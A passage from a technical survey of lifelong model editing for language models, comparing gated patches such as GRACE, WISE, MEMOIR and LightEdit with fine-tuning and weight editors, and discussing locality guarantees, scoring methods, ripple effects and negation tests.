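If no gate opens at any token, the patched model's output is identical to the original's. The proof takes two lines.

1. While the gate is closed, the patched layer returns f_l(h), so the model computes the original probabilities for the next token.
2. The same probabilities give the same next token, so the next step starts from the same text, and line 1 applies again.

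On inputs where the gate stays closed, the KL divergence between the patched and original models is exactly zero and their top-k overlap is 100%, however many entries the codebook holds. With random sampling, the two runs must use the same random numbers to produce the same output. The proof applies to any patch that leaves the original computation intact when its gate is closed. A penalty on weights or outputs can't guarantee unchanged behaviour, because it only discourages change.

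The proof does not show which inputs fall inside a radius. If the gate opens for an unrelated question, the stored value replaces the layer's whole output at that token, and the model may well give the edit's answer in full. Fine-tuning tends to shift many answers slightly towards each correction, whereas a gated patch leaves most answers unchanged but can make the model completely wrong on the few unrelated questions that fall inside its radii.

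Because the entries are separate, a developer can also inspect the codebook and delete a single faulty one, which isn't possible with a shared LoRA adapter.

### GRACE on small models

The original experiments are dated, because the models were small and the fine-tuning baselines trained on one correction at a time. Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 zsRE edits to a T5 model with 60 million weights, using 200 questions in five wordings each. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

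| T5 after 1,000 zsRE edits | Original test data | Past edits |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning, with periodic retraining on all past edits | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| GRACE | 0.69 | 0.96 |

GRACE nearly preserved the original score and kept almost all the edits. Periodic retraining kept slightly more edits but worsened the test score the most.

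GRACE can't change an answer when its gate is closed, so its drop from 0.72 to 0.69 must come from test questions on which the gate opened. The drop was larger in another experiment, in which a BERT model sorted US Supreme Court documents by topic. Its accuracy on older documents fell from 99% to 81% after 381 edits with GRACE, and to 52% with fine-tuning. GRACE's gate must therefore have opened on at least 18% of the older documents. The rules for assigning topics had changed over time, so a newer document could closely resemble an older one and still need a different label.

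GRACE stored the 1,000 zsRE edits in 137 entries, an average of 7.3 edits per entry, because different wordings of a question often shared an entry. The entries increased the model's size by 0.35%. The score of 0.96 on past edits includes those wordings, so it does not measure generality.

The largest model Hartvigsen and colleagues edited was GPT-2 XL. They took 1,392 false sentences from biographies written by GPT-3 and edited the model to give a higher probability to the true sentences from Wikipedia. The table gives perplexity, so lower is better.

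| GPT-2 XL after 1,392 edits | Web text | Edited sentences | Sentences that were already accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.98 | 132.7 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,449 | 28.1 | 107.8 |
| ROME | 30.3 | 103.8 | 14.0 |
| GRACE | 15.84 | 7.1 | 10.0 |

Fine-tuning ruined the model's predictions of ordinary text, while GRACE left them almost unchanged. But GRACE needed 1,341 keys because nearly every edit had a different answer. Accurate sentences in the same biographies became slightly harder to predict, which again means the gate opened on some of them.

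Searching the codebook made the T5 model 1.32 times slower on average. The delay stayed constant up to about 4,500 entries, because the computer compares h with all the keys at once.

The initial radius ε_0 controls the trade-off between locality and generality. With ε_0 = 0.1, the T5 codebook grew to 547 entries over 1,000 inputs, and 60% of unseen rewordings fell within an entry's radius. Larger values shrank the codebook to about 200 entries and extended the edits to more rewordings, but lowered scores on the original test data. Middle layers worked best, probably because their vectors for questions with the same meaning lie closer together.

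### Other gates

Other editors make the same kind of yes-or-no decision but differ in what the gate measures and what runs when it opens. The main ones are SERAC (Mitchell and colleagues), MELO (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), WISE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and MEMOIR (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025).

| Editor | What the gate measures | What runs when it opens |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Distance to the nearest stored vector | A stored output vector |
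| MELO | Distance to the nearest cluster of stored vectors | A small LoRA block |
| SERAC | A classifier's estimate that the question is in scope | A second language model |
| WISE | How much a side copy of the layer would change the output | The side copy |
| MEMOIR | Overlap between lists of the most active features | A few columns of an added matrix |

MELO is the most similar to GRACE. It trains a separate LoRA block on each batch of edits and groups the stored vectors into clusters, each with a radius. If a question's vector falls inside the nearest cluster, MELO loads the block linked to the closest stored vector in that cluster. Otherwise it loads zeros, and the layer computes Wx as before.

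On a similar T5 test, MELO scored 0.72 on the original test data, the same as the unedited model, and 0.98 on the edits. Ordinary LoRA, which has no gate and trains one shared adapter, scored 0.33 on the test data and 0.26 on the edits. Both methods froze the original weights, but the gate and separate blocks made a large difference. MELO also made edits about 50 times as fast as GRACE because it trained on 100 at a time. But one block can then hold 100 unrelated corrections, and a question that opens the gate by mistake goes through all of them.

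SERAC treats the original model as a black box and stores each correction as text. For a new question, a scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored correction applies. If the highest estimate is at least 0.5, a second, usually smaller model answers the question with that correction as part of its input. Otherwise the original model answers. Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier on pairs of corrections and questions labelled as in or out of scope, so it can learn to apply a correction to more than rewordings, including questions such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?"

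*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* tested SERAC with ten edits at once on deliberately difficult questions. On question answering, SERAC answered 91% of in-scope questions correctly and changed 2.8% of out-of-scope answers, while fine-tuning answered 32% correctly and changed 10.9%. On fact-checking, fine-tuning changed fewer out-of-scope answers than SERAC (0.2% compared with 5.1%), but its edits also succeeded less often (60% compared with 88%).

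WISE puts fine-tuning itself behind a gate. It copies the value matrix W of one feed-forward layer and trains only the copy, W′. The gate computes

Δ(x) = |a(x)·(W′ − W)|

where a(x) is the layer's list of activations. This is the size of the change that the copy would make to the layer's output. If Δ(x) exceeds a threshold, the copy runs instead of the original. The threshold is the smallest Δ of any edit so far, so one edit with a weak response makes the gate easier to open for every input.

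A loss trains the copy to distinguish edits from unrelated text. It penalises values of Δ above 5 on unrelated text, values below 20 on edits, and gaps of less than 10 between the two. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after one zsRE edit and after 1,000 sequential edits. Locality is the edited model's agreement with the original on questions from a different dataset.

| Llama-2-7B, zsRE | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
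|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a weight cap | 0.57 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.16 | 0.96 → 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 0.96 → 0.76 | 0.95 → 0.69 | 0.02 → 0.08 |
| GRACE | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.36 → 0.08 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.98 → 0.77 | 0.92 → 0.72 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| WISE without the loss for the gate | 1.00 → 0.84 | 0.96 → 0.79 | 0.93 → 0.72 |

Training with the gate's loss raised locality from 0.72 to 1.00 after 1,000 edits, but lowered reliability and generality by seven points each. Transformer-Patcher's memory losses involved a similar trade-off between locality and generality. WISE also retained fewer edits than GRACE. Its edits share one copy of the weights, so they can still interfere with one another despite the gate, while each GRACE entry has its own value.

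The perfect locality score depends on an easy test, because questions from another dataset seldom resemble the edits. When Liu and colleagues later tested WISE on unrelated questions from zsRE itself, it changed the first token of nearly half the answers.

### MEMOIR and a re-test from 2026

MEMOIR combines a gate with the idea behind sparse memory fine-tuning, that each edit should change only a few weights. It adds a matrix W_m, initially all zeros, next to the original value matrix W_0:

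output = W_0·a + W_m·(M ⊙ a)

The mask M is a list of ones and zeros that switches off most of the activations in a, so training on an edit changes only the columns of W_m whose activations stay on. To build the mask, MEMOIR averages the activations over the whole prompt and subtracts their average on 100 unrelated prompts. It then sets the k largest entries to one and the rest to zero, and shuffles the result with a fixed permutation. The shuffle moves the edits away from the features that matter most to the model, and because it is fixed, similar prompts still get similar masks.

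The gate compares a new prompt's mask with the masks of all past edits. In a hypothetical example with k = 4, a stored mask marks positions 2, 5, 9 and 14, and a new question's mask marks 2, 5, 9 and 20. The masks share three of four positions, an overlap of 0.75. If the threshold is 0.6, the gate opens and MEMOIR applies the stored mask, so the question activates exactly the columns the edit trained. Below the threshold, W_m stays off and the guarantee holds.

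In tests on Llama-3-8B, the distribution of overlap with the nearest edit peaked at clearly different values for edited, reworded and unrelated prompts. A threshold can therefore separate typical prompts well, but it can still misclassify prompts whose overlap falls between the peaks. Wang and colleagues extended their tests to 15,000 sequential edits and report a better overall balance of reliability, generality and locality than any earlier editor.

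In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) found that older gated editors did less well on newer models. They edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one fact at a time, using MQuAKE, a collection built for multi-step questions. They compared GRACE and WISE with their own editor, GLIME, which fine-tunes existing weights with replay and other protections. Under teacher forcing, locality was 57% for GRACE, 52% for GLIME, 33% for WISE and 0.4% for plain fine-tuning of selected layers. GRACE's lead over GLIME was wider in free generation, but its teacher-forced reliability was only 31%, compared with 94% for GLIME.

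The scoring may explain much of the 57% locality, which seems to contradict the guarantee. On zsRE, GRACE's locality was 38.8%. Liu and colleagues found that a closely related Llama model, without any edits, scored 38.5% on token accuracy against stored answers. If Jung and colleagues used a similar score, GRACE may have changed very little. Its reliability on zsRE, 37.8%, was also close to what Liu and colleagues measured for the unedited model, so the patch may hardly have acted.

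### A proof for ReLU networks

The two-line proof applies to any gate but doesn't describe where the gate opens. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) proved a result that describes this for ReLU networks. Such a network divides its inputs into regions with flat sides. Within each region, the same ReLUs are on for every input, so the network is a linear function there.

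Their method, REASSURE, repairs one faulty region A at a time. It uses linear programming to find the smallest correction of the form p(x) = c·x + d that brings the output within the required limits. A small support network g(x) equals 1 on A and falls steeply to 0 outside it. With K at least as large as |p(x)| for every allowed input, the patch adds

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

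to the network's output.

- Inside A, g(x) = 1 and K cancels. That leaves ReLU(p(x)) − ReLU(−p(x)), which equals p(x), so the correction applies in full.
- Where g(x) = 0, the two ReLUs receive p(x) − K and −p(x) − K. Neither can be positive, so h(x) = 0 and the output is exactly the original.

g(x) falls from 1 to 0 across a thin border between these two zones. Fu and Li prove that, if it falls steeply enough, regions that don't touch A don't change at all. Regions that touch A may change slightly, but if their outputs met the requirements before the repair, they still do.

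The theorem has several conditions.

- The network must be piecewise linear. ReLU layers and convolutions qualify, but a transformer's attention does not, nor do the smooth activation functions in most current language models.
- The inputs must lie within a bounded range, so that K exists.
- The acceptable outputs must form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable outputs is acceptable too.
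- The support network must be steep enough. The proof shows that a sufficient slope exists but gives no value for it.
- The patch must start from the network's input. Starting it at a later layer saves computation, but then the guarantee covers that layer's vectors and no longer the inputs themselves.

In experiments on image classifiers, REASSURE did far less damage than fine-tuning. Repairing 100 misread handwritten digits raised accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0% with REASSURE but lowered it to 81.9% with fine-tuning. Retraining on the original data and the corrections also reached 99.0%, so a developer who still has that data can avoid the damage without a patch. On photographs, 50 repairs with patches that started at a late layer lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 66.9%.

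Another test used a network that advises pilots how to avoid collisions. It had to recommend a strong right turn whenever another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. REASSURE repaired all 87 faulty regions without breaking any of the correct regions that Fu and Li checked. The repair applied to a known range of positions and angles, which a formula can describe exactly. No such formula exists for the set of questions that ask whom Grete Stern married, so editors of language models use similarity instead.

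### Why no radius is right

A similarity threshold must fail whenever an unrelated input is closer to the edit than a true rewording is. Let d(x) be the distance from input x to the stored edit, and let the gate open when d(x) < ε. If r is a rewording, u is an unrelated input, and d(u) < d(r), then any ε that opens the gate for r also opens it for u. Every threshold therefore misses the rewording, applies the edit to the unrelated input, or does both.

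- To correct r, the radius must satisfy ε > d(r). Then ε > d(u) as well, and the gate opens for u.
- To leave u alone, the radius must satisfy ε ≤ d(u). Then ε < d(r), and the gate stays closed for r.

No value of ε does both. The same argument applies to the overlap of masks in MEMOIR, the size of Δ in WISE and the probabilities in SERAC, because each method compares a single score with a cutoff.

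Such cases are easy to construct in ordinary language. One example is a correction to the answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" The question "When was Grete Stern married?" has almost the same wording, but its answer is a date, which the correction doesn't affect. "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" has a different structure but needs the new answer. If the date question is at a distance of 0.8 from the edit and the spouse question is at 1.2, a radius of 0.7 misses the spouse question, and a radius of 1.3 wrongly applies the correction to the date question. A radius of 1 makes both errors.

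Mitchell and colleagues measured how often their classifier correctly judged whether an input fell within an edit's scope, and they reported easy and hard cases separately. The hard out-of-scope inputs closely resembled an edit. The fact-checking data didn't separate easy from hard in-scope inputs.

| Correct decisions by SERAC's gate | Question answering | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | 98.5% | 90.9% (easy and hard) |
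| In scope, hard | 85.5% | – |
| Out of scope, easy | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Out of scope, hard | 96.7% | 70.6% |

The gate was almost perfect on easy out-of-scope inputs, which resemble the questions in most locality tests. In fact-checking, it opened for 29% of the hard out-of-scope inputs. The second model answered 98.7% of the hard in-scope questions correctly, so deciding when to use the correction was harder than applying it. Opening the gate for a hard out-of-scope question usually led to a wrong answer, because the second model answered only 4.2% of those questions correctly.

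In the WISE paper, Wang and colleagues tested GRACE on Llama-2-7B with initial radii of 1, 3, 10 and 500, and found low generality and high locality each time. GRACE's rule for splits explains why generality stayed low even at 500. With such a large radius, the next edit with a different answer is almost certain to fall inside it. The split then sets both radii to half the distance between the two edits, whatever the initial value was. From then on, the entry covers only rewordings within that distance, and later splits can shrink it further.

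Missed rewordings may explain only part of GRACE's low generality, which was 0.08 after 1,000 edits. The unedited Llama-2 model scored 0.36 on the zsRE questions, and if the gate had stayed closed on every rewording, the score should have stayed near that level. Some rewordings therefore probably opened the gate for the wrong edit, which would mean they lay closer to another question than to their own.

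### Changing what counts as similar

Adjusting the radius can't change which input is nearer, so a remedy has to change the similarity measure or store more examples. One option is to take the vectors from elsewhere in the model. Yu and colleagues measured a generality of 0.94 for GRACE on T5, where it compares vectors from the encoder, the part of the model that processes the question. Llama-2 has no separate encoder, so GRACE uses the vector at the last token, which Wang and colleagues argue represents the meaning of a question poorly. The T5 test was also easier, because the stream of edits included several wordings of each question. In MELO, comparing vectors from the first layer sharply reduced locality, because early layers respond mainly to surface patterns. MEMOIR's average over the whole prompt is another attempt to find a better vector.

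Storing several wordings of each correction lets many small zones cover an irregular scope. "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" can have its own key, with a radius too small to reach the date question. This avoids the conflict for wordings that a developer has anticipated or a user has reported. For a new wording, the gate still depends on the distance to the nearest key.

Training can also change the order of the distances, as WISE does with a gate loss that uses a sample of unrelated text. Similar edits remain hard to tell apart. After 3,000 zsRE edits, a version of WISE with several side copies selected the right copy only about 60% of the time. When Wang and colleagues replayed earlier edits and trained each new copy not to respond to them, the figure rose to nearly 88%.

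The most thorough remedy is a classifier that processes the correction and the question together. SERAC's faster classifier turns each text into a vector separately and then compares the vectors, which loses much detail. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, two statements differ only in reporting 105,000 or 111,000 coronavirus deaths in the United States. Their vectors may be almost the same, although one statement can be true and the other false. In fact-checking, when the classifier could compare the texts word by word, the share of out-of-scope answers that SERAC changed fell from 24.7% to 7.4%, and its success on in-scope inputs rose from 79.2% to 83.1%.

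The more accurate classifier is slower because it has to process every new question together with every stored correction, whereas a developer can calculate separate vectors for the corrections once and reuse them. With only ten corrections, fact-checking an input took 19 milliseconds instead of 7. A system with thousands of corrections would need a faster method to shortlist the likely ones, which would again rely on a simpler measure of similarity.

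## Whether a patch delivers the whole edit

A patch that rarely acts doesn't affect unrelated behaviour, but it may also fail to correct the mistake. An edit that corrects a model's answer about Grete Stern's husband should apply to three kinds of text.

- Rewordings, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"
- The same question inside a longer prompt, for example after an instruction, where the model must also finish its answer without adding anything false.
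- Facts that follow from the new one. If Stern married Horacio Coppola, her husband was Argentine.

GRACE, which acts when an input falls close enough to a stored vector, had trouble with reworded prompts on Llama-2. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports the same pattern after 2,000 sequential edits, where GRACE did best on locality (leaving unrelated behaviour unchanged) but poorly on rewordings. Longer prompts and questions about an edit's consequences are even harder to handle than rewordings.

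### Two ways to score the same edit

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues took the QAEdit questions from Natural Questions (questions people had typed into Google), TriviaQA (quiz questions) and OpenAI's SimpleQA. They tested three models and kept only the questions each model had answered wrongly, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 for each model. They made single edits and scored the results in two ways.

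| | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The bare question, worded as in the edit | An instruction to answer, then the question |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | Free generation |
| Length | Cut at the length of the correct answer | Ends when the model writes a stop token, such as a full stop or line break |
| Marking | Share of matching tokens | A second language model judges the answer |

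The next table shows the results for Llama-2-7b-chat. FT-M is the fine-tuning baseline, and WISE and GRACE are the two gated patches.

| After one QAEdit correction | Edited question, usual | Edited question, realistic | Rewording, usual | Rewording, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% | 96.6% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 74.4% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 79.1% | 45.0% |
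| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 90.0% | 32.8% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 87.7% | 12.2% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 38.3% | 8.7% |

Under the usual scoring, fine-tuning and the two patches, WISE and GRACE, look equally reliable. Under realistic scoring, fine-tuning corrected about three times as many answers as WISE and 50 times as many as GRACE. The patches also came last on Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, where WISE corrected 2.4% and 12.1% of the answers, respectively, and GRACE corrected 1.8% on both.

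Average reliability across all the editors and models also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact. So the fact that QAEdit is somewhat harder explains little of the drop.

GRACE's 1.2% is close to what the unedited model would score, because the test contains only questions that model got wrong. GRACE's higher score on rewordings is consistent with the edit having little effect. Yang and colleagues selected the questions by their original wording, so the unedited model would answer some rewordings correctly, by luck or because the new phrasing suits it better.

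### Added context and extra text

Yang and colleagues looked for the causes by changing the scoring one step at a time, using Llama-3-8b on 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Reliability on Llama-3-8b | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Instruction added to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
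| Free generation | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Second model as judge | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

The instruction was only "Please answer the question:", with a "Q:" before the question and an "A:" after it. Adding this disabled GRACE, probably because GRACE looks up the vector at the last token of the prompt. That token was a question mark during the edit and the colon after "A" in the test. The new vector apparently fell outside the radius, so the gate stayed closed. The 41.2% GRACE still scored under teacher forcing probably comes from tokens that any fluent model can predict from the earlier ones.

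Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in both patches' scores mainly to wrong text after the right answer. That explanation fits WISE, whose score fell from 48.2% to 10.8% when answers were no longer cut at the correct length, but not GRACE, whose score had already dropped to 0.3% when they were still cut.

However, GRACE had learned the corrections. When the researchers left out the instruction and cut the answers to length, the judge accepted 99.2% of them. When the model chose where to end its answers, the judge accepted 30.1%, compared with 20.2% for FT-M and 4.6% for WISE. GRACE did better than fine-tuning on the exact question it was trained on.

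One edited model correctly named Mary Kom as a member of India's upper house, then added a statement about the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. Another gave the date of April Fools' Day and added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated the right name over and over, which the judge was also instructed to reject. The published scores do not separate false additions from repetitions, though a user would mind a false addition more.

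### After 1,000 corrections

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 QAEdit corrections in sequence, one at a time. The table gives the realistic scores.

| | Llama-2: reliability | Llama-2: locality | Mistral: reliability | Mistral: locality | Llama-3: reliability | Llama-3: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 53.1% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 20.4% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| WISE | 19.5% | 18.4% | 6.0% | 0.3% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
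| GRACE | 1.5% | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 2.2% | 100% |
| ROME | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

No editor in the table did well at both making corrections and preserving unrelated answers. Fine-tuning kept the most corrections but ruined most of the unrelated answers, while GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but corrected almost nothing. WISE did poorly on both, despite its gate.

WISE's low locality is surprising because it scored between 97% and 100% on the same three models after 1,000 zsRE edits, and both tests took their unrelated questions from the same set. A likely explanation is that these questions resemble the QAEdit corrections, since both sets include questions from Natural Questions. A gate that has learned to open for ordinary search questions will then open for unrelated ones too.

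FT-M trained on each correction to completion before starting the next, so its results are weak evidence about fine-tuning with the repaired, breadth-first procedure. FT-M did best with a batch size of one, and neither FT-M nor MEMIT reached 30% on Llama-3 at any batch size. But the larger-batch version still finished one batch before starting the next, so it wasn't breadth-first either.

The results for GRACE also depend on the set-up. Even under the usual scoring, Yang and colleagues measured its reliability at 32% after 1,000 zsRE edits on Llama-2-7b-chat. Wang and colleagues had measured 93% in the WISE paper after the same number of zsRE edits on Llama-2-7B. Some of GRACE's failure in long sequences of edits may therefore come from its settings or from the software that Yang and colleagues used.

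Li, Wang and colleagues (*EtCon*, 2025) repeated the realistic test and included the unedited model. On QAEdit with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reliability after 1,000 sequential edits was 14.2% for GRACE, 14.6% for FT-M and 7.1% for WISE, compared with 9.8% for the unedited model. Fine-tuning had a clearer advantage on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where FT-M reached 34.1%, compared with 8.1% for WISE and 12.7% for the unedited model.

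*EtCon* also tests whether a second round of training can make a model start using an edit it has stored. The model writes several complete answers to each edited question, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. This raised reliability from 16.6% to 62.9% for Llama edited with FT-M on zsRE, but only from 2.8% to 5.2% for unedited Llama.

Li and colleagues conclude that the edits were in the weights but did not carry over to free generation. The comparison with the unedited model is weaker evidence than it looks, because this kind of training can only strengthen answers the model already gives occasionally. The reward also favours answers without extra text, so part of the gain comes from teaching the model to stop after answering. Still, the experiment shows that much of fine-tuning's failure in free generation can be repaired. GRACE fails for a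 different reason. While its gate is closed, the original model produces the whole answer.

### Facts that follow from the new one

Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of GRACE, which they call implication. Suppose a developer changes a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID. The model should then answer that the second-to-last pandemic was swine flu, but GRACE leaves its old answer to that question unchanged.

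A larger radius would not solve this, because each GRACE entry can produce only one answer. If the question about the second-to-last pandemic opened the gate, the model would probably answer "COVID", which is also wrong. Similarly, if asked "What nationality was Grete Stern's husband?", the model gives its original answer if the gate is closed and probably "Horacio Coppola" if it is open. Neither is "Argentine", because the patch stores an answer rather than a fact the model could reason with.

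A developer can add an entry for each consequence if there is a way to list them. *ChainEdit* (2025) lists them using logical rules. Suppose an edit makes Carol the father of Alice. One rule is that a person's mother is the father's spouse, so the system queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets "Mary", and changes Alice's mother to Mary. The method could supply corrections to a patch as easily as to a weight editor. But real families don't always follow the rule, and a wrong answer from the model about Carol's spouse would become a second false edit.

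An edit's consequences also make the gate's task harder. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* gives the example of changing the US president from Biden to Trump. The answer about the First Lady should then change too, but the answers about the country's capital and currency should not. All three questions concern the United States, so a question's similarity to the edit is a poor guide to whether its answer should change.

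Weight editors also fail to make many of the changes that should follow from an edit. The RippleEdits benchmark tests for these knock-on effects, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the benchmark's tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for three weight editors after 100 single edits about well-known subjects.

| Test question | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
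|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact, other name: the sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Fact about the new answer: the profession of Prince's sibling | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| Subject described indirectly: the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logical by-product: the new sibling's own brother | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Fact that should not change: Prince's mother | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

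AlphaEdit and SUIT scored perfectly when questions used another name for Prince, but failed on every indirect description of the subject. The three scores of zero may be partly due to the test questions, but the rest of the table also shows that changing shared weights does not make a model's answers reflect what a new fact implies.

### Patches that store the correction as text

The previous limits apply to patches that store an answer. A patch that stores the correction as a sentence, as SERAC does, gives the model text it can reason from. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) introduces LightEdit, a newer system of this kind, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

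1. A search finds the stored corrections closest to the question.
2. A classifier reads the question together with each of these and estimates whether the correction is relevant. It keeps those that score at least 0.5.
3. If none remain, the unedited model answers, so the guarantee for closed gates applies.
4. Otherwise, the system puts the selected corrections before the question and lowers the score of the old answer's first token.

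The initial search keeps the classifier's workload small when there are many corrections. The table shows the results on zsRE and on RIPE, a set of questions about ripple effects.

| | zsRE: reliability | zsRE: generality | zsRE: locality | RIPE: reliability | RIPE: generality | RIPE: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 28.5% | 27.0% | 100% | 29.6% | 27.1% | 100% |
| GRACE | 28.5% | 27.1% | 100% | 37.0% | 27.2% | 100% |
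| AlphaEdit | 91.4% | 57.3% | 37.9% | 98.3% | 48.2% | 28.6% |
| LightEdit | 95.4% | 94.8% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 96.3% | 99.8% |

On zsRE, GRACE scored almost the same as the unedited model, so its perfect locality came from changing almost nothing. LightEdit had nearly the same locality, and its edits carried over to almost every rewording, so a patch can have high locality without being narrow.

LightEdit's scores probably overstate how well it would work for users. The unedited model already scored 28% on the new zsRE answers, which suggests lenient scoring. Some ripple questions may also be easy for a system that places the new fact in the prompt, because a model can answer some questions in RippleEdits by copying from the edited fact, without any reasoning (*PropMEND*, 2025). LightEdit also needs a trained classifier, a store of corrections and extra processing for each question.

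### Preference training and the use of edited facts

Another way to make edits more useful is to protect the model's general behaviour while changing its weights. GLIME, the editor that Jung and colleagues tested in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, does this with three additions to ordinary fine-tuning. Its loss at each edit is

L = L_edit + L_pref + 0.1 · L_replay

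L_edit is the usual loss on the new answer, and L_replay is the same loss on a few earlier corrections. L_pref comes from unrelated conversations. For each conversation u, the training data contains a better response y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, and

L_pref = −log σ( log p(y⁺ | u) − log p(y⁻ | u) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better response becomes more likely relative to the worse one. GLIME also removes from each gradient the directions that recent edits used, so that new corrections disturb old ones less.

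The evaluation included two tests of whether a model can use a new fact. For example, one edit states that jazz was created in Indonesia. In the multiple-choice test, the model has to pick Indonesia over the old answer, an unrelated answer and "uncertain". In the multi-step test, it has to name the country where the music played by Hamid Drake, a jazz drummer, was created. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the full sequence of edits, with free generation.

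| | Edited question | Rewording | Multiple choice | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 3.5% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| WISE | 19.3% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 60.4% | 51.4% | 43.4% | 7.9% |
| GLIME | 83.0% | 80.0% | 63.3% | 18.4% |

GLIME did far better than the patches, but it still failed on more than four-fifths of the multi-step questions. The scoring was also more lenient than in the Mirage study, because an answer counted as correct if the right text appeared anywhere in the first 16 tokens, even if the model added something false.

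Preference training mattered most in the multiple-choice test, where the score fell from 63.3% to 1.4% without it. Success on rewordings fell only from 80.0% to 74.5%, so the model had evidently kept most of the new facts. It may have lost the ability to answer in a multiple-choice format. If so, part of what looks like a failure to use an edit is damage to a general skill.

The unedited model scored 57.1% on locality under teacher forcing, the same as GRACE, which confirms that GRACE's low figure came from the scoring. GRACE also scored the same as the unedited model on five tests of general skills. WISE preserved most of its commonsense and science scores, but its score fell from 50.3% to 12.9% on a reading test and from 53.2% to 20.9% on following instructions. GLIME stayed within five points of the unedited model on four tests and improved on the reading test.

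### Do edits rely on shortcuts?

A model can give the new answer without having learned what the correction means. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this by negating the prompt. They edited models with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English", then prompted them with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned what the edit means should name a language other than English.

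Each dataset supplied 2,000 edits, made in batches of 100. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the edited model gave the new answer to 98.2% of the original CounterFact prompts and to 69.4% of the negated ones. On zsRE, the figures were 95.5% and 87.0%. Conversely, after edits stating that the answer was *not* a given word, such as "English", the model still completed 81.5% of the positive CounterFact prompts with that word.

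In a second test, the model had to classify the edited statement as true or false. After MEMIT edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model gave the new CounterFact answer 93.4% of the time but classified only 37.3% of the new statements as true. Liu and colleagues argue that editing links a name directly to a target word, largely regardless of the words between them.

The negation results are less conclusive than the true-or-false results. The main tables don't show how often an unedited model makes the same mistake with facts from its original training, so a general weakness with negation could explain part of the failure. The effect also varied by dataset. On WikiCounterfact, another collection of false facts, MEMIT's edits succeeded on 77.5% of prompts and carried over to only 6.2% of negated ones.

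All nine editors in the study, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, first locate where a fact is stored and then calculate a change to those weights. The study does not test GRACE, WISE, SERAC, Transformer-Patcher or plain fine-tuning, so its results do not favour either patches or fine-tuning. GRACE seems open to the same criticism, since its stored vector pushes the model towards "English" whenever the gate opens, whether or not the sentence contains "not".

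### Whether edits survive later training

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after correcting it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to the earlier edits across 254 combinations of model, dataset, editor, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then fine-tuned them on commonsense or multi-step questions unrelated to the edits.

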